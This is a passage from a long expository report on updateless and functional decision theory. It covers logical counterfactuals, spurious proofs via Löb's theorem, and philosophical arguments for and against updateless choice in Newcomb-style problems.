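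An agent could try to avoid this problem by asking what would happen if it used a different function, rather than if its own function returned something else. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the function the agent really has. To get the right answer, the agent would have to imagine that anyone predicting its real function would expect that function to behave like the replacement. This again requires the agent to suppose that a fixed function has a different output.

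### Cutting a graph of logical dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted FDT to use an operation that takes any logical statement and revises the agent's probabilities to describe a situation in which that statement is true. They found it unclear how to define one, so they instead assume that the agent already has a graph showing how changing one logical fact would affect everything else.

In Newcomb's problem, the graph has a node for the output of the agent's decision function, with arrows to both the agent's act and the predictor's forecast. The agent sets the node to "one box" and follows the arrows. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the opaque box is then 99% likely to be full, and the expected payoff is $990,000. Setting the node to "two boxes" gives an expected payoff of $11,000.

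The arrows stand for what Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world that compute the same sum both depend on the same mathematical function, even if they have different designs and no shared history. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are not connected in this way, because making one a different color would not have changed the color of the other. The same distinction keeps FDT from mistakenly refusing the eggs Benedict in Skyrms's example, where the lesion is correlated with the choice but doesn't depend on the function that makes it.

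This works only if someone supplies the right graph. Pearl worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but there is no equivalent method for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and are not sure it can be solved within Pearl's framework. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* concludes that FDT would need something like a formal theory of logical causality.

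Soares and Fallenstein explain that the graph is hard to draw because the agent would have to recognize which algorithm a physical object runs, even if someone has written the program in another language or deliberately disguised it. Finding exact copies would not be enough, because an imperfect link can also change the decision. Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite the rest of the time. If the graph includes this link, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, and the agent should cooperate. If the graph leaves the link out, the comparison is 2p against 2p + 1 again, and the agent should defect.

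In that example, the opponent's program refers to the agent's. Other programs may be correlated with the agent's algorithm without mentioning it, or may rely on a rough model of the agent's behavior. Soares and Fallenstein see no clear rule for how a change to one algorithm should affect such programs.

### Searching for proofs

A program that describes the whole environment, including the agent, already determines what depends on what. In *proof-based UDT*, the agent uses such a program to look for proofs of statements of the form "if my algorithm returns a, the outcome is o". It doesn't have to find copies of itself first, because a valid proof covers all of them.

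In Soares and Fallenstein's procedure, the agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it checks whether Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that one of its acts leads to that outcome. It performs the first act for which there is a proof. Against its twin, it starts with the payoff of 3 and finds no proof for either act, since the twin always matches it. It then tries the payoff of 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates.

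No computer could run this procedure in full, because it requires determining whether a proof exists at all. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical program. The more serious difficulty is that a conditional in formal logic is true whenever its first part is false, which makes its "if" weaker than the one in "what would happen if".

Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go with a very simple choice. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The universe is a program that returns whatever amount the agent takes. The agent knows both programs, including its own, and works as follows:

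1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y".
2. On finding such a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. If the search ends without one, take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

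Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that P is provable. With enough time, the agent finds a proof.
2. In P, the $5 bill comes out ahead, so the agent takes it.
3. The universe returns $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so "if I take $10, I get $0" has a false first part. By the rules of formal logic, this half is true as well.
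5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 4, so it proves this conditional.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no logical error, and everything in P is true of this agent. The system can also prove that taking the $10 leads to $10, which doesn't conflict with the spurious proof because the agent never takes the $10. More thinking time doesn't help, since the agent goes wrong only when it has enough time to find the proof.

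This agent treats the two bills differently, because it takes the $5 after finding a proof and the $10 by default. It could instead search from the shortest proofs to the longest and act on the first one that assigns a payoff to each bill. In this simple universe it would take the $10, because the sensible proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer as the universe becomes more complicated, whereas sensible ones do. In a universe that gives the same payoffs by a more roundabout calculation, the agent may find a spurious proof first.

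Searching from the best outcome downward gives better protection. In the choice between the bills, Soares and Fallenstein's procedure first looks for a proof that taking $5 leads to $10. Such a proof could exist only if the system could prove that the agent doesn't take the $5. But the agent would take the $5 if it found the proof, which would make the system inconsistent. If arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof. The agent then finds a proof that taking $10 leads to $10, and takes the $10. The general version of this argument, which Soares and Fallenstein credit to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, shows that the procedure reaches the best outcome it can prove when the algorithm it evaluates is itself.

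The guarantee disappears when the procedure evaluates something else. Suppose a program always returns "Low", and High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Since the program provably never returns Med, the statement "if it returns Med, the outcome is 3" is trivially true. If the procedure checks Med before High, it names Med as the program's best option. This suggests that a formal conditional is not what people mean when they ask what would happen, even if one doubts that such a program has any options. Soares and Fallenstein raise that doubt by asking whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

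Proof search also helps little when outcomes depend on chance, or when other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do. Even when every proof is available, the choice can look wrong. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor and writes 9, expecting it to foresee this and write 1. The agent does so, and gets $1 to the human's $9 despite being the better predictor. Whether it should have written a higher number depends on whether the human would have chosen differently if the agent's policy had been different. The human's choice rested on general reasoning about UDT, and it is hard to say how that reasoning would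 have changed if the algorithm had returned a different number.

### Conditioning on one's own output

Dai reportedly prefers conditioning on the output, as in the formula for UDT 1.0. This approach doesn't need a graph or a proof, but it does need probabilities for logical facts that the agent has not worked out, including facts about its own algorithm.

As in EDT, the formula is undefined for an act that the agent is certain not to perform, because it would require dividing by zero. In standard probability theory, every logical truth has probability 1, so an agent that knows its own source code and its input already knows its output. The approach therefore works only for agents whose knowledge of logic is incomplete.

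Uncertainty makes the formula usable, but the formula can still give bad answers. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. That inference is reasonable, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if she took the $1, because she would end up with $99 less than if she took the $100.

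The same kind of inference can keep an agent from ever taking the better option. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure it will take the $5 bill. It believes it would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, which would cost $100 to repair. It therefore expects to gain $5 if it takes the $5 and to lose $90 if it takes the $10. So it takes the $5, as it predicted, and never learns anything that would correct its belief. Demski and Garrabrant use cosmic rays to make this point, as do Soares and Fallenstein. People can have odd thoughts of this kind too. Someone asked to imagine taking $5 instead of $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind!", but still takes the $10.

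One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each act and learn from the results. This is called *epsilon-exploration*, after the Greek letter that stands for the small probability of trying something else. The agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about normal ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes an agent do something different if it becomes too sure of its next act.

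Exploration teaches the agent what each bill is worth, but it can mislead an agent that other people can predict. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character who wants someone who wouldn't steal. If the agent steals only as a rare, random experiment, the theft may turn out well, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or may dismiss it as a one-off. A settled policy of stealing would lose the agent the job. The experiment shows what happens when the agent steals unpredictably, but a UDT agent needs to know what would happen if its algorithm predictably told it to steal.

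### An agent that predicts itself

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) try to get sensible answers from conditioning by having the agent predict its own behavior as well as its observations. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, they describe an agent that considers many possible "universes", each a program that generates both the agent's acts and everything it observes. The agent does not know which universe it is in, so it is also uncertain which policy it is running.

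When the agent considers an act, it conditions on performing it, which gives more weight to universes in which it was likely to perform the act and less to the others. If some universes contain another agent that runs a similar program, the agent's act becomes evidence about what the other will do. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gives probability α to universes where the other player is its exact copy, and that in the rest the other player cooperates with a fixed probability p. Suppose also that the agent considers itself equally likely to cooperate in both kinds of universe. Cooperating is then worth 2α + 2p(1 − α) and defecting is worth α + (2p + 1)(1 − α), so cooperating is better if α is greater than ½.

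The framework also gives a reason to expect similar agents. The agent's prior favors universes with short descriptions, and one program used twice has a shorter description than two unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a standard prior of this type, an agent's beliefs about its own policy are never fully independent of its beliefs about the environment.

They argue that this captures some of the core intuitions behind FDT without logical counterfactuals, which they call "not yet mathematically well-defined". The agent never supposes that a known algorithm returns a different output than it does. It only considers which universe it is in, and its knowledge is consistent with more than one. To avoid dividing by zero, they require every act to have a positive probability after every possible history. A broad enough range of universes ensures this, such as one that includes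 a universe where everything is random.

Positive probabilities are not necessarily sensible, however, and the $5 bill shows why that matters. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any fixed policies, there are beliefs under which every agent considers its own policy the best response and never sees evidence to the contrary. For example, an agent may never depart from its habits because it believes that doing so would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs "dogmatic" and note that the link between acts and evidence could make the problem worse than it is for ordinary agents. More active exploration could correct the beliefs, but random experiments could also disable the agent.

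The framework's account of stable behavior among several agents also needs counterfactuals about acts that never occur. If an agent's policy gives an act zero probability, the account relies on a separate distribution, supplied from outside, for what the other agents would do if the agent performed that act. FDT likewise relies on a graph that somebody has to supply.

The framework covers only part of what UDT requires. Its agent conditions on everything it has observed, so the framework is a form of EDT and not an updateless theory. If the agent held a Low card in a single game with Bob, it would give no weight to universes where the card was High and would show the card. The framework is also an idealization that no computer could run. Its agents can predict one another consistently only because they all consult the same imaginary source of answers to questions that no program can settle.

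### Which conclusions depend on the missing theory

It is usually easy to see what a UDT agent should do in a textbook problem, even without a theory of logical counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because we look at the problem from outside. The description already separates the agent from the rest of the world and specifies how the payoffs depend on what the agent does, so we can try different agents and see which does best. Each agent has its own output, so comparing them involves no contradiction. An agent inside the problem has only one algorithm and has to work out for itself how the payoffs depend on that algorithm.

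The results for the umbrella and the urn do not depend on the missing theory of logical counterfactuals, because nothing in those cases responds to the agent's algorithm itself. In the card game and in counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, the problem description specifies how outcomes depend on the agent's policy. Bob knows Alice's policy, and Omega's forecast always matches what the agent would do. Anyone who accepts the description can fill in the table, and any adequate theory would have to agree with that table.

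The theory matters more when the connection is loose. In counterfactual mugging, paying is worthwhile if the agent's answer raises the chance of a favorable forecast by more than one percentage point. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent's algorithm, the increase is large. If the predictor relies only on the agent's age and occupation, FDT would treat the connection as a mere correlation, like the color of the calculators, and the agent should keep its $100. But a predictor might have studied how people reason about such offers without ever examining this agent. Nobody has the theory needed to say how much that predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm returned "refuse". The same theory is needed for cooperating with an opponent who thinks in a roughly similar way, and for refusing a blackmailer who has only a rough idea of how the victim decides.

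## The case that the updateless choice is the rational one

Defenders of UDT admit that it sometimes requires an agent to give up money for nothing in return. They argue that agents who do this still end up richer on average and never have a reason to bind themselves in advance to choosing differently. Abram Demski adds an argument about what a decision problem must be like before anyone can use it to compare theories. Much of this case was first made for FDT and other relatives of UDT, but it applies to UDT wherever those theories recommend the same act as UDT.

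### Who ends up richer

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box full. Suppose the prediction is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent's policy. There are four policies to compare.

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
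| leave the $1,000 | take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| leave the $1,000 | leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| take both boxes | take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| take both boxes | leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

The first policy wins $1,000,000 in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty and the agent takes the $1,000, which adds $10 to the average. The third policy, which CDT and EDT agents follow, wins $1,001,000 when the predictor makes a mistake and $1,000 otherwise.

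Anyone who sees that the box is full would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares find this reasoning appealing, but they reply that an agent inclined to act on it will find the box empty in 99 cases out of 100. Critics object that someone who already knows which case is real should not judge the choice by an average over all the cases.

Many people find the updateless answer more natural in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a stranger dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the stranger, being left to die would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent has nothing to gain by paying. It can foresee this in the desert, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves it behind. A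 policy of refusing to pay loses $990,000 on average, compared with $10,990 for the updateless policy of paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems equivalent, and subtracting $1,001,000 from every outcome of the box problem does give the outcomes of the hitchhiker's problem. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may be reacting to the image of death in the desert, or to the thought of betraying someone who saved their life, and they put little trust in intuitions that change with the framing. But a person who pays out of gratitude or honesty cares about something besides the $1,000. If keeping a promise is worth more than $1,000 to the hitchhiker, CDT also recommends paying. The two problems are therefore equivalent only for someone who wouldn't mind cheating the driver.

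The computer virus case gives similar results if the blackmailer misjudges victims 1% of the time. A victim who would pay the $100 million faces the virus 99% of the time and loses an average of $99 million, while one who would refuse faces it 1% of the time and loses an average of about $1.5 million.

Soares and Fallenstein describe another kind of blackmail that works on EDT agents but not on CDT agents. A trading program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then asks the program for $100 million, but only if one of these is true:

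- there is no scandal, and the program would pay
- there is a scandal, and the program would refuse

The message explains this rule without revealing which of the two is true. An EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. But paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. With a policy of paying, the program loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, or $100.2 million on average. With a policy of refusing, it loses only $0.6 million on average.

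| Problem | Best policy by the prior | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take one box | takes both | takes one |
| Transparent boxes | leave the $1,000 if the other box is full | takes both | takes both |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | pay | refuses | refuses |
| Virus blackmail | refuse | pays | pays |
| Scandal blackmail | refuse | refuses | pays |

A person could do better by following CDT in some problems and EDT in others than by always following either one. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a reason to doubt both theories, and they think FDT's main attraction is that it gets the better result in each case with a single rule. UDT chooses the best policy in all five problems, given that the problems specify how outcomes depend on the agent's policy.

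### Testing acts and testing theories

Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the question that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem have long put to people who take two. The philosopher Preston Greene argues that both sides have the facts right but are running different experiments. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who changes one thing, such as the drug, and observes the effect on the disease. A decision theorist can change either the act or the theory the agent uses.

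Greene illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce. A psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a $1,000 bill. Last Friday, he deposited $1,000,000 in your account if he expected you to refuse. To test the act, we hold Friday's deposit fixed, and everyone who accepts is $1,000 richer than if they had refused. To test the theory, we compare people who decide in different ways and let the psychologist forecast each person's choice. Those whose theory tells them to refuse usually have the million.

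Greene thinks the second experiment is the one that measures rationality. Lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, but it would be odd if rationality did too. Once we control for the other obstacles, we should expect the most rational people to do best. Greene made a similar argument in *Rationality and Success* (2013), which proposes that agents choose the plan that would have been best "at the beginning" instead of the act that is best now. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone could agree it would be good news that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since she will get more of what she wants. They add that if CDT were the correct theory of rationality, parents would have a reason to keep their children from learning it.

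The traditional reply is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Problems can be invented that do reward a bad theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who gives money only to people whose rule is to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet, which is no good reason to adopt the rule. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice it expects, not to how the agent reaches it, so a CDT agent that took one box for any reason would be just as likely to find the million. Greene makes this a condition of a fair test: the theory an agent uses may affect the payoffs only through what it leads the agent to do. A demon who kills followers of CDT is no evidence about the merits of CDT, just as poisoning everyone who took a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug is worse than a placebo. The transparent boxes, the hitchhiker and both kinds of blackmail meet Greene's condition.

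This reply removes one excuse for CDT's poor results, but a supporter of CDT can still say that rational people sometimes do worse than irrational ones. Greene thinks anyone who measures rationality by the effects of acts should accept this.

The argument also supports theories other than UDT. Greene considers several that put success first:

- McClennen's resolute agent takes one box only if someone warns it about the predictor in time for it to make a plan.
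- Meacham's agent picks the strategy that looks best from its initial beliefs, which is close to UDT. If it counts only causal effects, however, the best strategy in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the prediction has happened yet. With a near-perfect predictor, it plans to take one box only if it gives a probability above 0.001 to the prediction still being in the future, and it is hard to say what that probability should be for an agent without any evidence.

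Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem because it uses logical dependence rather than causation in time. But Greene's own test is causal. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, the agent's choice of theory cannot affect the forecast, and Greene says such a case tests whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. UDT recommends taking one box even in that case. Defending that recommendation by its results requires taking into account the logical link between the agent's algorithm and the forecast, and nobody has a complete theory of such links.

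### Agents that would not change how they decide

Suppose a CDT agent learns that it will face the transparent boxes tomorrow, after a predictor has studied it overnight. It knows it will take both boxes, so it expects $11,000. If it could bind itself today to leaving the $1,000 when the other box is full, it would expect $990,010. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,010 for a contract that forces it to leave the $1,000 in that case, even though it would otherwise consider doing so a mistake. An EDT agent should be willing to pay the same amount.

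A UDT agent wouldn't pay for a contract that binds its choices, because the contract could only hold it to the policy it would follow anyway or to one with no higher expected utility under its prior. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had committed to it. Actual commitments take foresight and often cost money.

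Yudkowsky and Soares use the same kind of offer to separate Newcomb's problem from cases like Skyrms's eggs Benedict, where an act is a sign of a hidden disease but not a cause of it. Before the forecast, a CDT agent would gladly commit to taking only one box, because this would make the predictor more likely to fill it. It would turn down a commitment to refuse the eggs, because refusing them would not make its arteries any healthier. So even by CDT's own reasoning, the predictor differs importantly from the disease, although both are correlated with what the agent does.

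This report calls an agent *dynamically consistent* if it never wants to bind itself to a different choice. Academic philosophers often mean only that an agent never abandons a plan it has made. A CDT agent can meet that weaker standard by predicting its own future choices and planning around them. If it expects to take both boxes tomorrow, it doesn't plan to do otherwise, so it breaks no plan when it takes them. It would still pay for the contract, though, so it isn't dynamically consistent in the stronger sense.

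Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct theory of rationality should recommend its own use. CDT advises an agent to stop using CDT for predictions that nobody has made yet, but to keep using it for those already made. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce and Simon Burgess, accept this and hold that inconsistency over time can be rational. In their view, the contract is a good buy because signing it affects the forecast, and by tomorrow nothing can affect it. Recommending both acts is not contradictory. The objection has force only for someone who thinks a theory of rationality should remain the right one to use after the agent learns how the world responds to it.

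The updateless agent is indifferent to contracts only if other people respond to what it would do, not to whether it has signed something. If the driver in the desert could read a contract but couldn't read the agent's face, a UDT agent would pay for an enforceable contract like anyone else. Self-endorsement is also not enough to make a theory good, because an agent with an absurd prior would choose an absurd policy and see no reason to replace it.

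### Why information does no harm

Economists commonly assume that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, since it can always ignore what it learns. EDT breaks this rule in the transparent problem. If an EDT agent wore a blindfold and the predictor forecast its blindfolded choice, it would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, take one box and average $990,000. If it sees the boxes, it averages $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares note that such an agent would pay for a blindfold, and on these figures it should pay up to $979,000.

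The blindfold costs a UDT agent $10 on average. With or without it, the agent leaves the $1,000 when the other box is full. If it can see, it also takes the $1,000 when the other box is empty, which raises its average from $990,000 to $990,010.

The reason is that new information gives the agent more policies to choose from. The agent can still follow any policy it had without the information, by doing the same thing whatever it learns, so its best policy can't have a lower expected utility than before. An EDT agent has the same policies available, but it can't count on itself to follow them. After it sees a full box, it will do what looks best given a full box, and the predictor knows this.

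The updateless agent therefore doesn't need to avoid learning things. Yudkowsky describes learning, from this point of view, as reacting to new information the way one's past self would have wanted. The exception is when someone punishes the agent just for having the information, since ignoring it wouldn't prevent the punishment. The guarantee also covers only expected utility under the agent's own prior. An agent that pays Omega in counterfactual mugging loses $100 after learning how the coin landed. If its prior was badly wrong, the policy that looked best may do poorly in practice.

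### Putting a decision procedure into a problem

Most arguments about decision theory start with a situation and the question of what someone in it should do. In *Coherent Care*, Demski (2026) calls a description of an agent's beliefs and available acts a *decision-point*, and argues that a proper decision problem should also specify how an agent could get into that situation and what would happen if it decided one way or another.

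Demski treats a decision theory as a procedure that takes a decision-point and returns an act. A decision problem is like a machine that takes any such procedure, calls it at one or more decision-points, and outputs a complete history of what happened and its utility. The output can depend on which acts the procedure returns but not on how the procedure works, a restriction similar to Greene's condition for a fair test. The best procedure is the one that achieves high expected utility in a wide range of problems.

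For the transparent boxes with a perfect predictor, the machine is easy to build:

1. Consult the procedure as if the agent were looking at a full box.
2. Fill the box if the procedure leaves the $1,000, and otherwise keep it empty.
3. Show the agent the real boxes and consult the procedure again.

This works for every procedure, including those that never get to see a full box.

The Smoking Lesion, a medical problem that philosophers often use against EDT, is harder to construct. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Of people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The pleasure of smoking is worth 1,000 utility, and not dying of cancer is worth 1,000,000. As with the eggs Benedict, a CDT agent smokes, while an EDT agent, on the usual account, refrains.

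Demski points out that a CDT agent that knows how it decides cannot believe the description of the smoking lesion problem. Suppose half of the population has the lesion, and that 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. A smoker then has a 90% chance of having the lesion. If everyone were a CDT agent, they would all smoke, with or without the lesion, so a smoker's chance of having it would be only 50%. CDT agents who believed the original statistics about themselves would therefore be wrong, and if the statistics describe other people who decide differently, a CDT agent has no reason to apply them to itself.

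Greene reaches a similar result by stipulating that a fair test must give agents accurate beliefs. The lesion then develops at the same rate whatever the agent does and whatever theory it follows, so an agent that refrains from smoking only loses the pleasure of it. Demski doesn't fault CDT for the mismatch, which means that a CDT agent can never be in the problem as described. If anything, this counts in CDT's favor, since we shouldn't criticize a procedure for what it would do in a situation that cannot arise. But we also can't use the problem to compare CDT with another theory, since a fair comparison requires a problem that fits both.

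### Two ways for beliefs to be accurate

A problem is *calibrated* for a procedure if the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens when an agent using that procedure faces the problem. Demski offers two ways to make this definition precise.

*Observation calibration* requires the agent's beliefs to equal the true probabilities given the observation that comes with each consultation of the procedure. The requirement doesn't apply if the observation never occurs. The transparent boxes pass this test for every procedure, because whenever an agent really sees a full box, the box is full. The predictor may also consult the procedure about a full box that never exists, but this doesn't count against the agent's beliefs, because the agent didn't really observe anything.

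*Subjective-state calibration* is stricter. It requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate across every occasion on which the procedure holds them, including those that occur only in a predictor's imagination. The simple version of the transparent problem fails this test for an agent that takes both boxes, because the predictor consults a version of the agent that is certain the box is full, and then leaves the box empty. Repairing the problem requires the agent to believe only that the box *appears* to be full, and to allow that the agent itself may exist only in the predictor's imagination.

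The two notions favor different theories. Under observation calibration, an agent can be certain of something that is false in the hypothetical case where the predictor consults the agent. An agent that updates then can't know that its answer may decide whether the box gets filled. A UDT agent does well because it considers the whole problem. Under subjective-state calibration, predictors can't mislead the agent in this way, and updating gives it the information it needs to choose well.

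Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems. A method called superconditioning treats almost any change of belief as ordinary conditioning in a larger set of possibilities, and it can turn essentially every problem of the stricter kind into one that is observation calibrated. Converting problems in the other direction seems to require limits on what predictors can do. Using the stricter notion also requires taking a position on self-locating belief, since the agent may be in the same state several times in one run of a problem. Demski is unsure of this preference, though, and could imagine concluding that the two notions are equally general.

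If we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average performance, UDT is optimal. It leaves the $1,000 in the transparent problem and pays in counterfactual mugging. Demski also uses this argument to reply to people who think UDT and its rivals answer different questions. But someone who thinks an agent should ignore branches it knows to be unreal can accept Demski's claims about calibration and still refuse to judge procedures by their average performance.

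David Lewis gave a reason to reject calibration itself. He agreed that Newcomb problems cannot arise for a fully rational agent that knows itself well, but he wanted decision theory to guide partly rational agents too. Demski thinks this makes sense if decision theory is meant to give advice, but less sense if it is meant for designing a good procedure, because nobody deliberately puts flaws in a design. Demski accepts that real agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and regards calibration as a stand-in for a more realistic theory of how agents learn.

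### The missing prior

*Coherent Care* also concedes that UDT has a drawback. A decision-point contains the agent's present beliefs but not its prior, which someone has to supply. UDT therefore specifies an optimal procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure that is optimal for all of them.

In counterfactual mugging, for example, once the coin has landed heads, the agent's updated beliefs give tails a probability of zero, whether its prior probability was 50% or 0.5%. If the prior was 50%, a policy of paying Omega gains an average of $4,950 compared with refusing. If it was 0.5%, paying costs $100 in 99.5% of cases and wins $10,000 in the rest, for an average loss of $49.50. Because the agent's updated belief is the same in both cases, it can't determine which policy is better from that belief alone.

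CDT and EDT don't have this problem, because EDT needs only what is in the decision-point, and CDT needs only that and causal information. Demski says they meet a higher standard in this respect, even if they are optimal in fewer problems. The problem is small for an agent that already comes with a prior, as in many mathematical models. It is larger for an agent whose concepts change as it learns, since its original prior may not cover the possibilities it now considers.

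### When cooperators do worse

The argument from results works well when a predictor responds to a single agent, but it has problems in a population where only some agents follow UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists this case as an open problem.

Suppose 90% of a large population follows UDT, 10% follows CDT, and nobody can tell who follows which. They play a single prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, with the same payoffs as the one between twins: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

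The UDT agents know that they all run the same algorithm. If it returns "defect", everyone in the population defects and gets 1. If it returns "cooperate", a UDT agent gets 2 when it meets another UDT agent and nothing when it meets a CDT agent, which averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. So they cooperate, while the CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

The CDT agents get 1 more than the UDT agents whatever the mix. If the share of UDT agents is u, the UDT agents get 2u by cooperating, while the CDT agents get 3u + (1 − u) = 2u + 1 by defecting. The UDT agents still do better to cooperate than to defect as long as u is above one half.

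The setup seems to meet Greene's condition for a fair test, since payoffs depend only on what the players do. Yet the CDT agents end up richer, so the question "why ain'cha rich?" applies to the UDT agents instead. A CDT agent has no reason to switch, because becoming a UDT agent would lower its average from 2.8 to about 1.8. By CDT's own standard, then, an agent in this population should keep using CDT. The UDT agents don't want to switch either, because each reasons that if its algorithm led it to switch, the other UDT agents would switch too, and they would all end up with 1.

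The defectors' advantage depends on nobody recognizing them. If the UDT agents could identify the CDT agents, they would defect against them and cooperate with each other. The UDT agents would then average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, while the CDT agents would get 1.

When defectors go unrecognized, which choice wins depends on how many agents change at once. Defecting wins, 2.8 to 1.8, if we change only one agent's theory, but cooperating wins, 1.8 to 1, if we change the algorithm that 90% of the population shares. In the transparent problem, a predictor studies a single agent, so both tests favor leaving the $1,000. In the mixed population, the tests give different answers, and we can't tell from the results which test a rational agent should use. UDT compares outcomes by changing the shared algorithm because it treats the agent's choice as a choice for every copy of that algorithm. This is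 one of the things its defenders need to justify.

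## The case for acting on what one now knows

Opponents of UDT judge an act by what it can still bring about, given everything the agent knows when it chooses. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen the coin land heads knows it can no longer get the $10,000, so that money gives it no reason to hand over $100. These critics can agree that a policy of paying was worth having before the coin landed, but they deny that this is a reason to pay now.

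The philosopher William MacAskill states a minimal version of this principle, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most utility. MacAskill and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz aimed their criticisms at FDT, but many apply equally to UDT, because both theories can require an agent to accept a loss for the sake of outcomes it knows will not occur.

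### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond derived much of standard decision theory from a related principle that he calls *consequentialism*. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), Hammond draws a decision problem as a tree. At decision nodes the agent picks a branch, and at chance nodes a lottery with fixed probabilities picks one. Every path through the tree ends in a consequence. A *behavior norm* specifies which moves are acceptable at each decision node, and Hammond places three conditions on it:

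1. *Unrestricted domain.* The norm covers every possible finite tree.
2. *Consistency.* The norm prescribes the same moves at a decision node whether the node lies inside a larger tree or starts a tree of its own.
3. *Consequentialism.* If two trees offer the same probability distributions over consequences, the norm selects the same ones in both, however the trees arrange the choices.

Suppose an agent gets $10 if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between $40 and a ticket with an even chance of winning $100. By consistency, it must choose after heads as it would if there had been no coin, so the tails prize cannot matter. Now suppose the agent has to choose before the toss. The same distributions are available, so by consequentialism it must make the same choice. In general, for any lotteries p, q and r and any probability α above zero,

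p is at least as good as q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r.

This is the independence condition, a controversial part of expected utility theory. Hammond's three conditions imply both independence and that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries. If the agent's behavior is also continuous as probabilities vary, the agent must maximize expected utility.

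Hammond calls consistency between plans and acts "almost tautological". An agent that reaches a node faces only the part of the decision tree that starts there, so an earlier recommendation to do something else does not bind it. If the agent cares about keeping its resolutions, breaking one is itself a consequence and belongs in the tree. Hammond's *Bayesian Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened Decision Trees* (2024) treats every decision node as the start of its own tree, which rules out any conflict between plans and acts by construction.

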